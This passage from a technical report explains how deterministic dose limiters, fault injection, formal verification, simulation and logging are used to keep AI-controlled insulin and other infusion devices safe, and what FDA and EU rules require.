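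Training staff to use the pumps better doesn't necessarily solve this. In 2018, Schnock and colleagues reported on a package of safety measures at nine hospitals. Errors fell overall, but the rate of potentially harmful errors did not change, according to the abstract on IVTeam, a website about intravenous therapy. The share of infusions with a wrong rate fell from 5.1% to 2.2%, but *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* reports that the drop was not statistically significant.

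A pump can prevent more errors if it receives the order for the individual patient. *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, by Skog, Rafie and colleagues, compares a US health system before and after it linked its pumps to the medical record, so that the record could program the pump. Medication administration errors fell by 16%, according to IVTeam's *Smart IV pumps and dose error reduction*, though some types persisted. An AI controller can't get the same benefit because it decides the dose itself, so there is no separate order to compare its command with.

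### When a normal reading hides decline

Automatic control can also do harm by hiding a patient's decline. Suppose a patient is bleeding slowly after surgery. A controller holds their mean blood pressure at 70 mmHg by raising the vasopressor from 0.05 to 0.18 micrograms per kilogram per minute over two hours. The hard limit is 0.20, so the limiter passes every command. The monitor's alarm doesn't sound because it is set at 60 mmHg. By the time the rate reaches the limit and the pressure drops, the patient has been bleeding for more than two hours.

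Without the device, a nurse would have had to keep raising the dose by hand, and the FDA points out that having to do so is also a warning sign. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* similarly raises the concern that closed-loop devices may give caregivers a false sense of security.

The same thing can happen with other therapies. A ventilator that raises inspired oxygen from 30% to 60% can keep saturation at 95% while the patient's lungs get worse. An insulin system can hold glucose near target during an infection by giving 50% more insulin. The increase in therapy is the sign of the problem, so the device should display the amount given and raise an alert when it climbs, even if the vital sign is normal. For the bleeding patient, an alert when the rate doubled would have come at 0.10, well before the hard limit. The drawback is that the device also raises an alert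 each time a patient needs more of the drug for a harmless reason, such as a new sedative that lowers blood pressure.

### Narrower limits for each person

Some harmful doses would fall outside a tighter limit. Liu, Avari and colleagues (2019), in *A Modular Safety System for an Insulin Dose Recommender*, combined a personalized safety constraint on recommended insulin doses with predictive alarms and advice on rescue carbohydrates. Eight adults who injected insulin tried the system for six weeks, and their glucose control improved overall. But this was a feasibility study without a control group, and it can't show how much the constraint contributed.

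The sensor example shows the benefits and drawbacks of a narrower limit. In the table, the limiter allows only part of the calculated correction when the sensor reads 190. The last two columns give glucose after that insulin has acted.

| Share of correction permitted | Dose | If true glucose was 110 | If true glucose was 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 units | 30 mg/dL | 110 mg/dL |
| 75% | 1.2 units | 50 mg/dL | 130 mg/dL |
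| 50% | 0.8 units | 70 mg/dL | 150 mg/dL |
| 25% | 0.4 units | 90 mg/dL | 170 mg/dL |

A limit of 50% keeps the person with the faulty sensor at 70 mg/dL, but leaves the person with the working one at 150. After the first dose has acted, the faulty sensor reads 150, and the limiter permits another 0.4 units, then 0.2, and so on. If the error lasts, that person's glucose still ends up near 30, but the narrower limit gives them several more hours to notice symptoms or test their blood.

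### Minimum doses

The lower limits described earlier protect against withheld therapy, but limiting the length of each suspension does not limit the total time suspended. If a device repeatedly suspended insulin for two hours and then resumed it for five minutes, the person would receive only 4% of their basal insulin.

A designer might instead require the device to deliver at least half the scheduled basal insulin over any four hours, which is 2 units for someone on 1 unit an hour. Those 2 units could prevent ketoacidosis if the sensor reads falsely low, but could lower glucose by a further 100 mg/dL if it really is low. The device could ask for a finger-stick test before going below the minimum, but a sleeping person can't provide one, so the designer has to decide whether the device should then follow the sensor or the minimum. Since severe low glucose is the more urgent danger, it makes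 sense to trust a low reading at first and sound a loud alarm if the suspension of insulin continues.

### A second sensor

A second sensor can let the limiter distinguish between the two people whose sensors both read 190. If the second sensor reads 112, the limiter can stop extra insulin, continue the basal rate and prompt for a finger-stick test. The FDA suggests that some devices may need to monitor their sensors for faults and gradual drift, and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode.

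Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With a third, the device could use the middle reading, but few people would want to wear three. Extra sensors also mean more interruptions. If each sensor is faulty on one day in 100, a device that falls back whenever two readings differ will do so on about two days in 100. Working sensors can also differ when glucose is changing quickly, so the device has to tolerate some difference, and errors smaller than that will go unnoticed.

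A second sensor of the same model may share the fault. Two sensors from the batches Abbott recalled could have given matching readings that were both too low. A blood glucose meter is a more independent check, and the FDA advised Libre users to rely on one when sensor readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations.

### Stopping an opioid pump

Monitoring the patient's response can catch an overdose whatever its cause, including one from an opioid pump. In patient-controlled analgesia, the patient presses a button for a small dose of a drug such as morphine, and the pump enforces a lockout between doses. One milligram every six minutes allows 10 milligrams an hour. Some patients need that much after surgery, but the same amount could stop another patient's breathing. A drowsy patient stops pressing the button, which offers some protection, but this fails if a visitor presses it for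 them or if the pump also runs a continuous infusion.

Some hospital systems therefore connect the pump to a breathing monitor, such as a pulse oximeter or a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath and counts breaths. If the patient takes fewer than, say, eight breaths a minute, the interlock pauses the pump and calls a nurse. The interlock responds the same way whether the syringe holds the wrong concentration, the nurse has mistyped the dose or the patient is unusually sensitive to the drug.

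The interlock acts only after breathing has slowed, and the opioid already in the body keeps working after the pump stops. An oximeter may react late if the patient is receiving extra oxygen, because saturation can stay normal while breathing becomes dangerously shallow. A capnograph usually detects the problem sooner, but its tubing can slip out of place and cause false alarms, each of which stops pain relief for someone who needs it.

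Hospitals can accept an interlock that interrupts a morphine pump because missing a few doses causes pain but is rarely dangerous, and staff can reverse an overdose with naloxone. The same interlock would be too dangerous for a vasopressor pump, and an insulin pump could use it only to stop delivery briefly. The wearer can detect missing insulin without relying on the glucose sensor by testing for ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis.

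### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative check can find a bias that no single command reveals. GlucOS does this when it limits how far its network can run ahead of a simpler controller. Another option is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control. At every cycle, the device updates a running total:

```
new total = max(0, old total + delivered dose − expected dose − slack)
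```

The check keeps a running total of how much the delivered doses exceed the expected doses, ignoring a small difference called the slack. The total can't fall below zero, so a period of low doses doesn't offset later high ones. When the total passes a threshold, the device raises an alarm. A second total, with the delivered and expected doses swapped, detects doses that are too small.

With a slack of 0.02 units and a threshold of 1 unit, the controller that gives 0.05 units too much per cycle adds 0.03 to the total each time. The alarm goes off after 34 cycles (just under three hours). By then the person has received 1.7 extra units, instead of the 4.8 they would have received overnight. If a controller stops giving insulin to someone who normally gets 1 unit an hour, the other total reaches the threshold in 80 minutes.

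What the check can find depends on where the expected dose comes from. If it comes from a standard controller that uses the same glucose reading, a faulty sensor distorts both doses, and they still agree. If it comes from the person's usual basal rate, every genuine correction for high glucose looks like a fault. In the sensor example, with the rate cap in place, such a check would raise the alarm after 25 minutes, when 1.25 of the 1.6 units had been delivered. The check works better against slow errors than fast ones. Illness would also set it off, but that alarm may be useful, since automatic control could otherwise hide the change illness causes.

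### Asking a person to check

A person can also review doses before the device gives them, but automation bias weakens this check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

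Reviewers may also become complacent, as the FDA warns. A good controller is likely to make this worse, because a nurse who has approved 500 sensible doses has little reason to examine the next one closely.

People who check a dose can reject one that is right. Lyons and colleagues describe a patient with poor kidney function whose doctors, after consulting pharmacists and microbiologists, had prescribed an antibiotic to be given over three hours. Nurses assumed the order was a mistake and gave the drug over three to five minutes, which is more common. In other cases, nurses in the same study noticed inaccurate prescriptions and gave the right treatment. An AI controller may command an unusual dose for a good reason, and a reviewer who sees only the dose can't tell whether to trust it.

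Review adds little if the reviewer has the same information as the device. A reviewer who sees a reading of 190, a target of 110 and a proposed dose of 1.6 units will find the arithmetic correct. To catch the sensor's error, they need a finger-stick result, preferably entered before the device shows its proposed dose so that the proposal doesn't influence whether they test. Testing every five minutes is too much to ask, but it may be reasonable before an unusually large correction.

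## Testing the limiter

A limiter may run for months before the controller sends it a dangerous command, so trouble-free use is weak evidence that it works. Testers have to supply the dangerous commands themselves. They start in software, where a test takes a fraction of a second and can't hurt anyone, then move to the real device and finally to people.

| Test | What a pass can establish | What it leaves open |
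|---|---|---|
| Worst-case commands | The limiter held against every command sent | Whether the limits suit the patient |
| Boundary values and units | The arithmetic is right at the extremes | Long sequences of commands |
| Lost data, restarts, clock changes | The limit survives these interruptions | Interruptions nobody thought of |
| Injected faults | How much harm known kinds of fault can do | New kinds of fault |
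| Formal proof | No input can break the stated rule | Whether the rule and its assumptions are right |
| Simulated patients | How the limits affect glucose in a model | People who differ from the model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real device enforces the limits in real time | How a real body responds |
| Clinical study | How the device and its users behave in daily life | Rare dangerous commands |

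### Replacing the AI with the worst commands

In the first test, a small program replaces the AI and sends the most harmful commands the testers can devise. If the limiter holds against all of them, it doesn't matter which ones a particular model would have sent. The result also stays valid after the manufacturer retrains the model, as long as the limiter and its connection to the controller don't change.

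One test can use the person from the earlier worked example, with a reading of 260 mg/dL, 1.2 units on board and a cap of 0.33 units per cycle. The program commands 25 units every five minutes while the reading stays at 260. If the decay of earlier insulin is ignored, the pump should deliver at most 2.8 units in the first hour, which is 1.0 unit of basal insulin plus the 1.8 units of room. The testers should calculate this figure with separate code written from the specification, because any error in reused limiter code would appear on both sides of the comparison.

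Besides large doses, which are the easy case, the test program should send negative doses, hundreds of commands in one second, and long runs of commands just below each limit. Another useful input is "not a number", the value a computer stores when a calculation such as zero divided by zero has no answer. In most programming languages, every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. A limiter that reduces a dose only if it is greater than the limit will pass this value to the pump, while one that passes only doses between zero and the limit will refuse it.

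Commands that are too small need testing too. Besides the tenfold overdose described earlier, Venugopalan and colleagues simulated a model that gave a tenth of the required insulin. Without their limiter, the three virtual patients they plotted spent most of their time with high glucose. With it, all three were in range more than 70% of the time. A limiter that only caps doses would have made no difference, but GlucOS also limits how far the network's dosing can fall below the simpler controller's.

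Testers can't try every sequence of commands, because even three possible doses per cycle allow about 150 million billion sequences over three hours. A search program can look for the most harmful sequences by trying some on a simulated patient, keeping those that lower glucose most, and varying them further. This estimates how much harm a controller can do without breaking any limit.

### Boundary values and units

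Errors often appear at the edge of a permitted range, so testers try values just below, at and just above each limit. They should measure what the pump delivers, because rounding can push a permitted dose over the limit. For example, if the cap is 0.33 units of insulin per dose and the pump rounds to the nearest 0.05 units, a dose at the cap becomes 0.35 units. Ten such doses in an hour would exceed the cap by a total of 0.2 units.

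Powers of two are also worth testing, because they mark the limits of what a given amount of memory can hold. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) lists recalls of diabetes devices that include two such cases. One glucose meter shut off at readings above 1,023 instead of warning of extremely high glucose. Another shut off when the user opened a results log whose number of entries was a multiple of 256. The Therac-25's position check also failed at 256.

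Errors in units of measurement can be much larger. Many countries measure glucose in millimoles per liter (mmol/L), and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit is about 2.8 mmol/L per unit. If someone enters 2.8 and the limiter treats it as mg/dL, the permitted insulin on board for the person in the example rises from 3 units to about 54. Time units cause similar errors. Zhou and colleagues had to divide OpenAPS's insulin rates by 60 to connect it to one of their simulators, because OpenAPS works in units per hour and the simulator works in units per minute. Without that step, every dose would be 60 times too large.

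To find such errors, testers can describe the same patient in both systems of units and check that the limiter permits the same dose.

### Missing data, restarts and clock changes

A sensor that keeps sending an old reading is harder to detect than one that stops sending readings, and it can defeat a limit on insulin on board. Suppose the reading sticks at 260 mg/dL and the limiter keeps permitting 3 units above the basal level. With a four-hour duration setting, those units wear off at about 1.75 units an hour, and the controller may replace them as they do. The extra insulin can lower glucose by nearly 90 mg/dL every hour while the display still shows 260. To pass this test, the limiter has to detect that the reading is old or has stopped changing.

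When readings are missing, GlucOS switches from the neural network to the simpler controller and estimates the missing values for about 30 minutes, then returns to manual dosing. A tester would try gaps of 25, 30 and 35 minutes, readings that arrive out of order, and a single reading in the middle of a long gap.

A restart can erase the dose history. To test for this, the tester has the pump deliver 3 units, cuts the power, restarts the device and commands another large dose. A limiter that has lost its record will permit 3 more units, and the total of 6 could lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. The tester should also cut the power while the motor is moving. If the device records a dose only after delivering it, the dose in progress may go unrecorded. If it records the dose first, a crash makes it count insulin it didn't deliver, which is usually the safer error. OpenAPS depends less on its own memory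 because it reads the last five hours of history from the pump. A limiter without that history could withhold all extra insulin until any dose missing from its record would have worn off.

These tests have to move the clock backward as well as forward. Suppose the pump has just delivered 4 units when the clock moves back an hour, as it does each autumn in many countries. The dose is now recorded as an hour in the future. With a four-hour duration setting, the formula given earlier for insulin on board then returns −2.2 units instead of 4, which overstates the controller's remaining allowance by 6.2 units.

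### Injecting faults

In fault injection, testers deliberately corrupt a value inside a running system and watch what happens. Zhou and colleagues built a testbed that connects two insulin controllers to two patient simulators and uses software to inject three kinds of fault. They matched each kind to real recalls.

| Fault | What the software does | A similar recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Replaces a value with zero | A pump stopped delivering insulin if the user did not respond properly to certain error messages |
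| Hold | Keeps repeating an old value | A receiver froze on its start-up screen and showed no new glucose readings |
| Offset | Adds or subtracts an amount | A cancer drug, hydroxyurea, could make a sensor read too high |

In another recall on their list, a handheld unit slowed down after about two months of use, and its bolus calculator then failed to subtract the right amount of insulin on board. A test that restarts the device every morning would miss this fault, so some tests have to run for months without a restart.

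In their earlier study of safety monitors, Zhou and colleagues injected 882 faults into OpenAPS for each of ten virtual patients, keeping the corrupted values within the acceptable range. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise. OpenAPS has a maximum insulin rate, but 33.9% of the runs still reached a hazard, meaning a high and rising risk of dangerously low or high glucose. The share ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across patients. Forcing the insulin rate or the glucose reading to its maximum did the most damage, because the extra insulin kept acting after the fault had ended.

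For each run, testers need to record separately whether the limiter enforced its limit and whether the patient came to harm. They also need a matching run without the fault. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the hazard began before the fault, so the fault can't have caused it. On average, about three hours passed between a fault and a hazard, so a test that ends after an hour would miss many hazards.

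A limiter can also create hazards. When Zhou and colleagues let several monitors correct commands, the best one prevented 54% of the hazards and introduced 8 new ones. A decision-tree monitor prevented 40.3% but introduced 227 new ones, because it often intervened when nothing was wrong.

Communication faults need their own tests because they are common. Over eleven months of use by one person, 96.5% of GlucOS's control cycles ran successfully and 2.1% failed because of communication with the pump, which is about six of the 288 cycles each day. The tester should drop, delay, repeat and reorder messages. The most dangerous case may be a lost confirmation, in which the pump delivers a dose but the controller never receives the reply and sends the command again. To pass, the pump must detect the repeated command and deliver the dose only once.

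### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input at once, including those no tester would think of. The programmer writes down what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code must guarantee afterward. A program then checks whether the guarantee always follows. For a simple limiter, the two statements might be:

```
before:  limit ≥ 0
after:   0 ≤ output ≤ limit
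```

Code that outputs the smaller of the command and the limit fails this check, although it looks correct. If the command is −5, the output is −5. The programmer can fix this by replacing any negative output with zero, and the proof then succeeds.

Venugopalan and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own system when they verified 31 properties of eight functions, for example that the basal rate never exceeds the maximum in the user's settings and falls to zero when current or predicted glucose is at or below a shut-off level. Seven of the nine bugs they found involved delivery commands with invalid values, such as negative doses, basal doses lasting zero seconds, and doses that ended before they started. All nine were in surrounding code, such as the code that handles user settings, and none were in the core algorithms, where the researchers had expected most of them.

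A proof applies to the code the prover checked, which may not be the code on the device. GlucOS is written in Swift, Apple's programming language, and no tool could translate it automatically into Dafny, the prover's language. The researchers translated it by hand, line by line, and ran matching tests on both versions. Small differences can survive this process, such as in how the two languages handle numbers. Dafny's standard real numbers are exact, whereas Swift's decimal numbers are rounded and can take the value "not a number".

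The proof also depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. In GlucOS, these include that no other software sends boluses to the pump, that the phone stores data correctly, and that sensor readings are within 10% of true glucose. The guarantee would not apply to the faulty sensor in the earlier example, which read 190 when true glucose was 110, an error of 73%.

A proof also cannot show that the limit is right for the patient. Venugopalan and colleagues list another assumption, that the limiter's settings suit the user.

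### Simulated patients

To find out what a limit does to a patient's glucose, testers need a model of the body. The best-known one for insulin is the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua. According to Zhou and colleagues, in 2008 this simulator became the first of its kind that the FDA accepted as a substitute for animal testing. Its differential equations track how glucose moves between the blood and the tissues, how the liver produces glucose, and how insulin travels from under the skin to where it acts. The 2013 version has 30 virtual patients, each defined by a set of values for the constants in these equations.

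In each cycle, the simulator calculates glucose and adds sensor noise. The controller and limiter respond with a dose, and the simulator applies it to the virtual patient. The testbed's simulated pump also trims any command that exceeds the range of a real pump. This makes the simulation more realistic but can hide a limiter failure. If the limiter lets through a command for 500 units, the virtual patient receives only the pump's maximum, so testers should check the limiter's output before the pump trims it.

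Zhou and colleagues compared their simulations with a six-month clinical trial of 168 people. They fitted the models to ten days of data from each of five participants and tested them on the remaining 170 days. In one example, simulated glucose followed the real trace closely for six hours and then drifted, which they attribute to food and activity the model couldn't predict. The UVA/Padova version also reproduced very high and very low readings poorly. They then used two controllers to treat simulated versions of trial participants.

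| Share of time | Clinical trial | Glucosym simulator with OpenAPS | UVA/Padova with a basal-bolus controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 66.2% | 93.5% | 79.5% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 32.1% | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 1.75% | 2.56% | 0.05% |

They interpret the higher time in range as a sign of better control, but the testbed did not yet include full models of meals and activity, so its virtual patients were probably easier to treat. The last row matters most for a limiter, because a simulator that rarely produces low glucose could make a poor limiter look safe. Low glucose took up about a thirty-fifth as much time in the UVA/Padova simulation as in the trial, though a different controller may explain part of the gap.

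### Judging whether a model is credible

The FDA's closed-loop guidance treats credibility as a question about a model's particular use. A simulator that predicts average glucose well after ordinary meals may still be wrong about a fivefold overdose. The agency recommends that manufacturers follow V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which separates two questions:

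- **Verification:** does the software solve the model's equations correctly?
- **Validation:** do the model's predictions match measurements from experiments or patients that nobody used to build it?

Manufacturers should also explain why any process the model leaves out is unlikely to change the results, and test how much the results vary between patients.

The model used to test a limiter generally differs from the one used to design it, and the FDA expects the test model to be more detailed. Suppose the limiter and the simulator both assume that insulin acts for four hours. The limiter's estimate of insulin on board will then be right in every run, so the test can't show what happens to someone whose insulin acts for six hours.

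Some events are missing from the simulators altogether. Venugopalan and colleagues write that they did not simulate their check for sudden changes in insulin sensitivity because existing simulators don't support changes in physiology.

### What 3,000 runs without a failure mean

Suppose testers draw 3,000 scenarios at random, run each one once, and the limiter never fails. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be:

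```
(1 − 0.001)^3000 = 0.0497
```

That is just under 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The rule of three, used earlier for the AIDANET trial, gives the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of runs. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. If the testers then fix the bug, they have to restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs tested different software.

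A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. If each run represents a day, that rate would allow 100 failures a day among 100,000 wearers. Showing a rate below 1 in 1 million takes 3 million runs.

The runs also have to be independent. Repeating an identical scenario with a deterministic limiter adds nothing, because the result will be the same. Reusing patients also limits what the test can show. If the 3,000 runs involve only 30 virtual patients, each is tested 100 times, but the sample is still only 30 patients. If none of them has a failure, testers can conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 10 patients would have one, even if the 30 were a random sample of real people. The number of patients matters because Zhou and colleagues found wide variation between them.

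The bound covers only the conditions the testers sampled. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) gives results with 95% confidence for a simulated adolescent who eats two, three, four or five meals a day. They don't cover exercise, a blocked tube or a stuck sensor. If none of the 3,000 scenarios includes a restart, the test provides no evidence about restarts.

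### Hardware-in-the-loop testing

Simulations leave out the device itself, so hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real device to a simulated patient. A computer calculates the patient's glucose level and sends it to the device as a sensor signal. The device runs its software and moves its motor, while an instrument measures the fluid that comes out and sends the measurement to the computer. Testers can pull out the battery, block the tubing or crash the controller's processor in the middle of a dose. They can also check whether the limiter shares a fault with the controller.

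Test equipment can distort the results, so the FDA asks manufacturers to measure the equipment's accuracy and delays and allow for them. A pump running at a basal rate of 1 unit an hour delivers about 0.8 milligrams of fluid every five minutes, so even slight evaporation can spoil the measurement. The agency also wants a pump's accuracy tested over periods no longer than the control cycle, because a pump that is accurate over an hour might deliver nothing in one cycle and twice the intended dose in the next.

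These tests run in real time, so 3,000 runs of 12 hours would take about four years on one test bench. It makes sense to do the large numbers of runs in simulation and save the bench for the worst cases found in simulation and for faults that only appear in hardware.

The same equipment can test how people respond, for example by having a nurse handle a fallback alarm while the simulated patient's condition worsens. The FDA recommends giving participants the same training that real users will receive. If the instructions rely on the user to notice a danger and step in, the FDA also wants test results showing that this is adequate protection.

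### Clinical testing

The FDA's guidance gives no specific recommendations for clinical studies, because closed-loop devices and their risks vary too much. The agency encourages manufacturers to discuss their study plans with it.

Researchers can first have the AI and limiter compute doses without the pump delivering them. Comparing these doses with the patient's actual treatment shows how often the limiter would have intervened. Once the system controls the pump, a study can show whether the limits are too tight, how often the device enters fallback mode, and what people do when it does. The FDA recommends collecting data on faults and fallback modes during clinical studies, because some mistakes people make with automation appear only in real use.

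Even a large trial provides little evidence about rare failures. In the trial that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, 112 people had a closed-loop system for six months, or about 20,000 patient-days. If a trial of that size had no limiter failures, and each patient-day were treated as independent, the result would support a failure rate below about 1 in 6,800 patient-days. The limiter might also never have received a dangerous command during the trial. Researchers should therefore report how many commands exceeded a limit as well as how many patients were harmed.

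### Logging enough to find the fault

When a patient is harmed, investigators need to know which part of the device failed. The FDA recommends logging the system's variables and settings, changes of mode, user inputs, clinicians' interventions and anything else needed to find the root cause. Investigators can't tell a controller fault from a limiter fault using only a record of delivered doses. For each cycle, the log should also contain the command, the limit in force and the dose the limiter passed on. The table shows how these entries help locate the fault, with all doses in units.

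| Command | Limit | Passed on | Delivered | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | The controller; the limiter worked |
| 4.00 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 | The controller and the limiter's check |
| 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | The controller, and the settings or readings behind the limit |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.60 | The pump, or a command sent twice |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | The reason for the refusal, which may have been correct |

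To explain a wrong limit, investigators also need the glucose reading and its age, the limiter's estimate of insulin on board, the rule that set the limit, the patient's settings and the software version. They can then replay the cycle on the same limiter software. If it repeats the wrong decision, the cause lies in its code, settings or inputs. If it makes the right one, they should suspect corrupted memory or a hardware fault. A false sensor reading may leave every dose entry looking normal, so the log should include finger-stick results.

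As with the dose history, the limiter should write its own entries. Each entry needs a number that always increases, so that a clock fault can't scramble the order of events. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 90 days of entries at 200 bytes per cycle take up about 5 megabytes.

Testers can check the log during fault injection. One engineer injects a fault, and another, who doesn't know which, tries to identify it from the log alone. If the second engineer can't, the log needs more entries before the device reaches a patient.

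## What regulators and standards require

A manufacturer that has tested its limiter also has to satisfy regulators, who work from documents with different legal force. Laws and regulations are binding. Standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them, but a manufacturer that departs from a widely used one has to show safety another way. Guidance describes a regulator's current thinking, and manufacturers may take a different approach if it satisfies the law.

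Most of the main documents require manufacturers to keep risk acceptable and let them choose how. None requires a separate deterministic limiter between an AI controller and the patient, but two binding rules come closer: a US rule on pumps that take commands from other devices, and an EU rule on devices that deliver energy or substances.

| Document | Force | Does it require a limiter? | Does it require independence from the controller? |
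|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 880.5730 (insulin and other pumps that accept outside commands) | US law | Not by name, but the pump must stay safe when it receives out-of-range data | No |
| 21 CFR 862.1356 (glucose controllers) | US law | No; it requires controls for each hazard | No |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Non-binding | No; it recommends considering constraints | No |
| ISO 14971 (risk management) | Standard | No; it requires acceptable risk | No |
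| IEC 60601-1 (electrical safety) | Standard | No; it requires safety after any single fault | Often in effect |
| IEC 60601-1-10 (closed-loop controllers) | Standard | Limits belong in the loop's specification, but the manufacturer sets them | No |
| IEC 62304 (software) | Standard | No | Only where the safety argument relies on it |
| Medical Device Regulation | EU law | Not by name, but the device must have means to prevent dangerous releases | No, but it requires protection after a single fault |
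| AI Act | EU law | No; it requires acceptable risk and robustness | No; redundancy is one option |

### US rules for insulin pumps and controllers

The FDA regulates the parts of an automated insulin system separately, so that one company's algorithm can work with another's pump. An alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump can take commands from an outside controller (21 CFR 880.5730). An interoperable automated glycemic controller is the software that calculates and commands the doses (21 CFR 862.1356). Both are class II devices, the middle of three US risk classes, and both are subject to special controls, which are binding requirements for one type of device.

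The pump rule comes closest to requiring a limiter. An ACE pump must continue to operate safely when it receives data outside the bounds its manufacturer specifies. If those bounds are 0 to 5 units for an automatic dose, a command for 400 units must not endanger the patient, whatever made the controller send it. But the manufacturer could instead set the bounds at 0 to 25 units. A 20-unit command for a small child would then be within bounds, and the manufacturer would have to deal with it under the rule's general duty to control hazards.

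The pump must also keep therapy safe when it loses contact with the controller, for example by returning to a preprogrammed rate. It must record the commands it receives, the drug it delivers, and any alarms or malfunctions.

The controller rule is broader. According to its text in the FDA's December 2025 clearance of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, the manufacturer must provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic situations
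- a study showing that people can use the device safely
- specifications for the sensors and pumps that may connect to the controller, and for the device that runs it
- test results showing that therapy stays safe when communication fails and when it returns
- measures to control the hazards of the whole system
- a plan for dividing complaints, investigations and injury reports among the companies involved.

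Neither rule specifies where a limiter should run. If the controller's manufacturer relies on a limiter in another company's pump, it has to include that function in its specification for compatible pumps and make sure each pump meets it. Several of the controller rule's requirements call for measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so the agency could insist on a limiter for a particular device even though the rule doesn't mention one.

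A small change to a controller can require a full review. Insulet wanted to let Omnipod 5 users choose a glucose target of 100 mg/dL, when the lowest available was 110. It submitted a 510(k), an application to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The main clinical evidence was a trial on simulated patients, which compared the new target with real-world results at the old one. The FDA cleared the change after 176 days.

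These two rules don't cover closed-loop vasopressor or anesthesia devices. The FDA classifies such devices by their own risks, and some need premarket approval, its most demanding review, as Sedasys did.

### What the closed-loop guidance asks for

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers all these therapies. The FDA recommends in it that manufacturers consider constraints on delivery. The guidance is final but non-binding, so a manufacturer can legally leave a constraint out. But the FDA also asks manufacturers to justify in their application which of its recommendations apply to their device, so a company that submits an AI controller without a dose limit should expect to explain why.

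The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. Instead, the FDA advises manufacturers to discuss a learned controller's design and test plan with it through the Q-Submission program before applying. A manufacturer could ask whether the FDA would still accept tests with worst-case commands after the model is retrained, or what evidence would show that the limiter is independent.

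For any learned controller, the FDA asks that the application describe the model's architecture, how the manufacturer collected and labeled the data and trained the model, and which data it kept for testing. The application should also explain how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device.

The guidance mentions the FDA's quality system regulation, which changed in February 2026 to adopt ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. Manufacturers selling in the United States now have to follow this standard, which was once voluntary. The standard covers how a company controls its design process but doesn't set limits on therapy.

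### Updating the model while the limiter stays fixed

A manufacturer may want to retrain its controller every few months, which would be difficult if each version needed a review like the one for Omnipod 5. Under US law, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application, describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, changes consistent with it need no new 510(k), as the FDA explains in its clearance letter for UpDoc, an insulin-dosing program.

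For AI devices, the FDA's separate guidance on these plans calls for three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Nothing in this framework prevents a manufacturer from updating a model behind a fixed limiter. A plan for an insulin controller might work as follows:

1. The manufacturer may retrain the neural network on new data from the same kind of patients, but may not change its inputs or the commands it can issue.
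2. The limiter's code, its limits and its connection to the controller stay identical to the cleared version, and an automatic check confirms this before each release.
3. The new network has to match the old one on time in range and time below 70 mg/dL, overall and in each age group.
4. The limiter may not intervene much more often than before. If interventions rise from 20 a day to 60, the manufacturer does not release the update.
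5. If an update fails a test or needs a looser limit, the manufacturer goes back to the FDA.

The fixed limiter makes this plan easier to defend because the largest permitted dose stays the same after retraining. The third step is still necessary because a retrained network could give too little insulin for months without breaking a limit.

A manufacturer can also keep the dosing logic fixed and change a limit, as UpDoc's plan allows. UpDoc's software helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjustment, and the software calculates instructions for the patient but does not command a pump. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, every change under the plan must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", but the plan lets UpDoc raise or lower the maximum dose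 that clinicians can configure.

The two provisions are compatible, because a program can apply a new maximum as consistently as an old one. But a clinician who hears that the dosing logic is fixed might wrongly assume that the maximum is fixed too. The plan also allows UpDoc to add carbohydrate counting and sliding scales, which set a dose by glucose range, although changes may not alter "core clinical decision-making". It is hard to distinguish a new dosing feature from a new clinical decision. A plan for a closed-loop device should therefore list the numerical limits separately and state whether each one can change.

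UpDoc describes its product as the first FDA-cleared software device with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). That claim conflicts with the MedTech Dive report, described earlier, that no marketed device uses generative AI in a regulated way. What the FDA reviewed may explain the conflict. The agency's summary describes a conversation service and a separate clinical service, but doesn't mention a language model. The engineering consultancy Innolitics interprets the clearance as covering a conversational layer around a deterministic protocol. That design resembles a limiter, except that the protocol computes the dose itself instead of checking one from the model.

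### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices that rely more on generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it released a discussion paper with 26 questions, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

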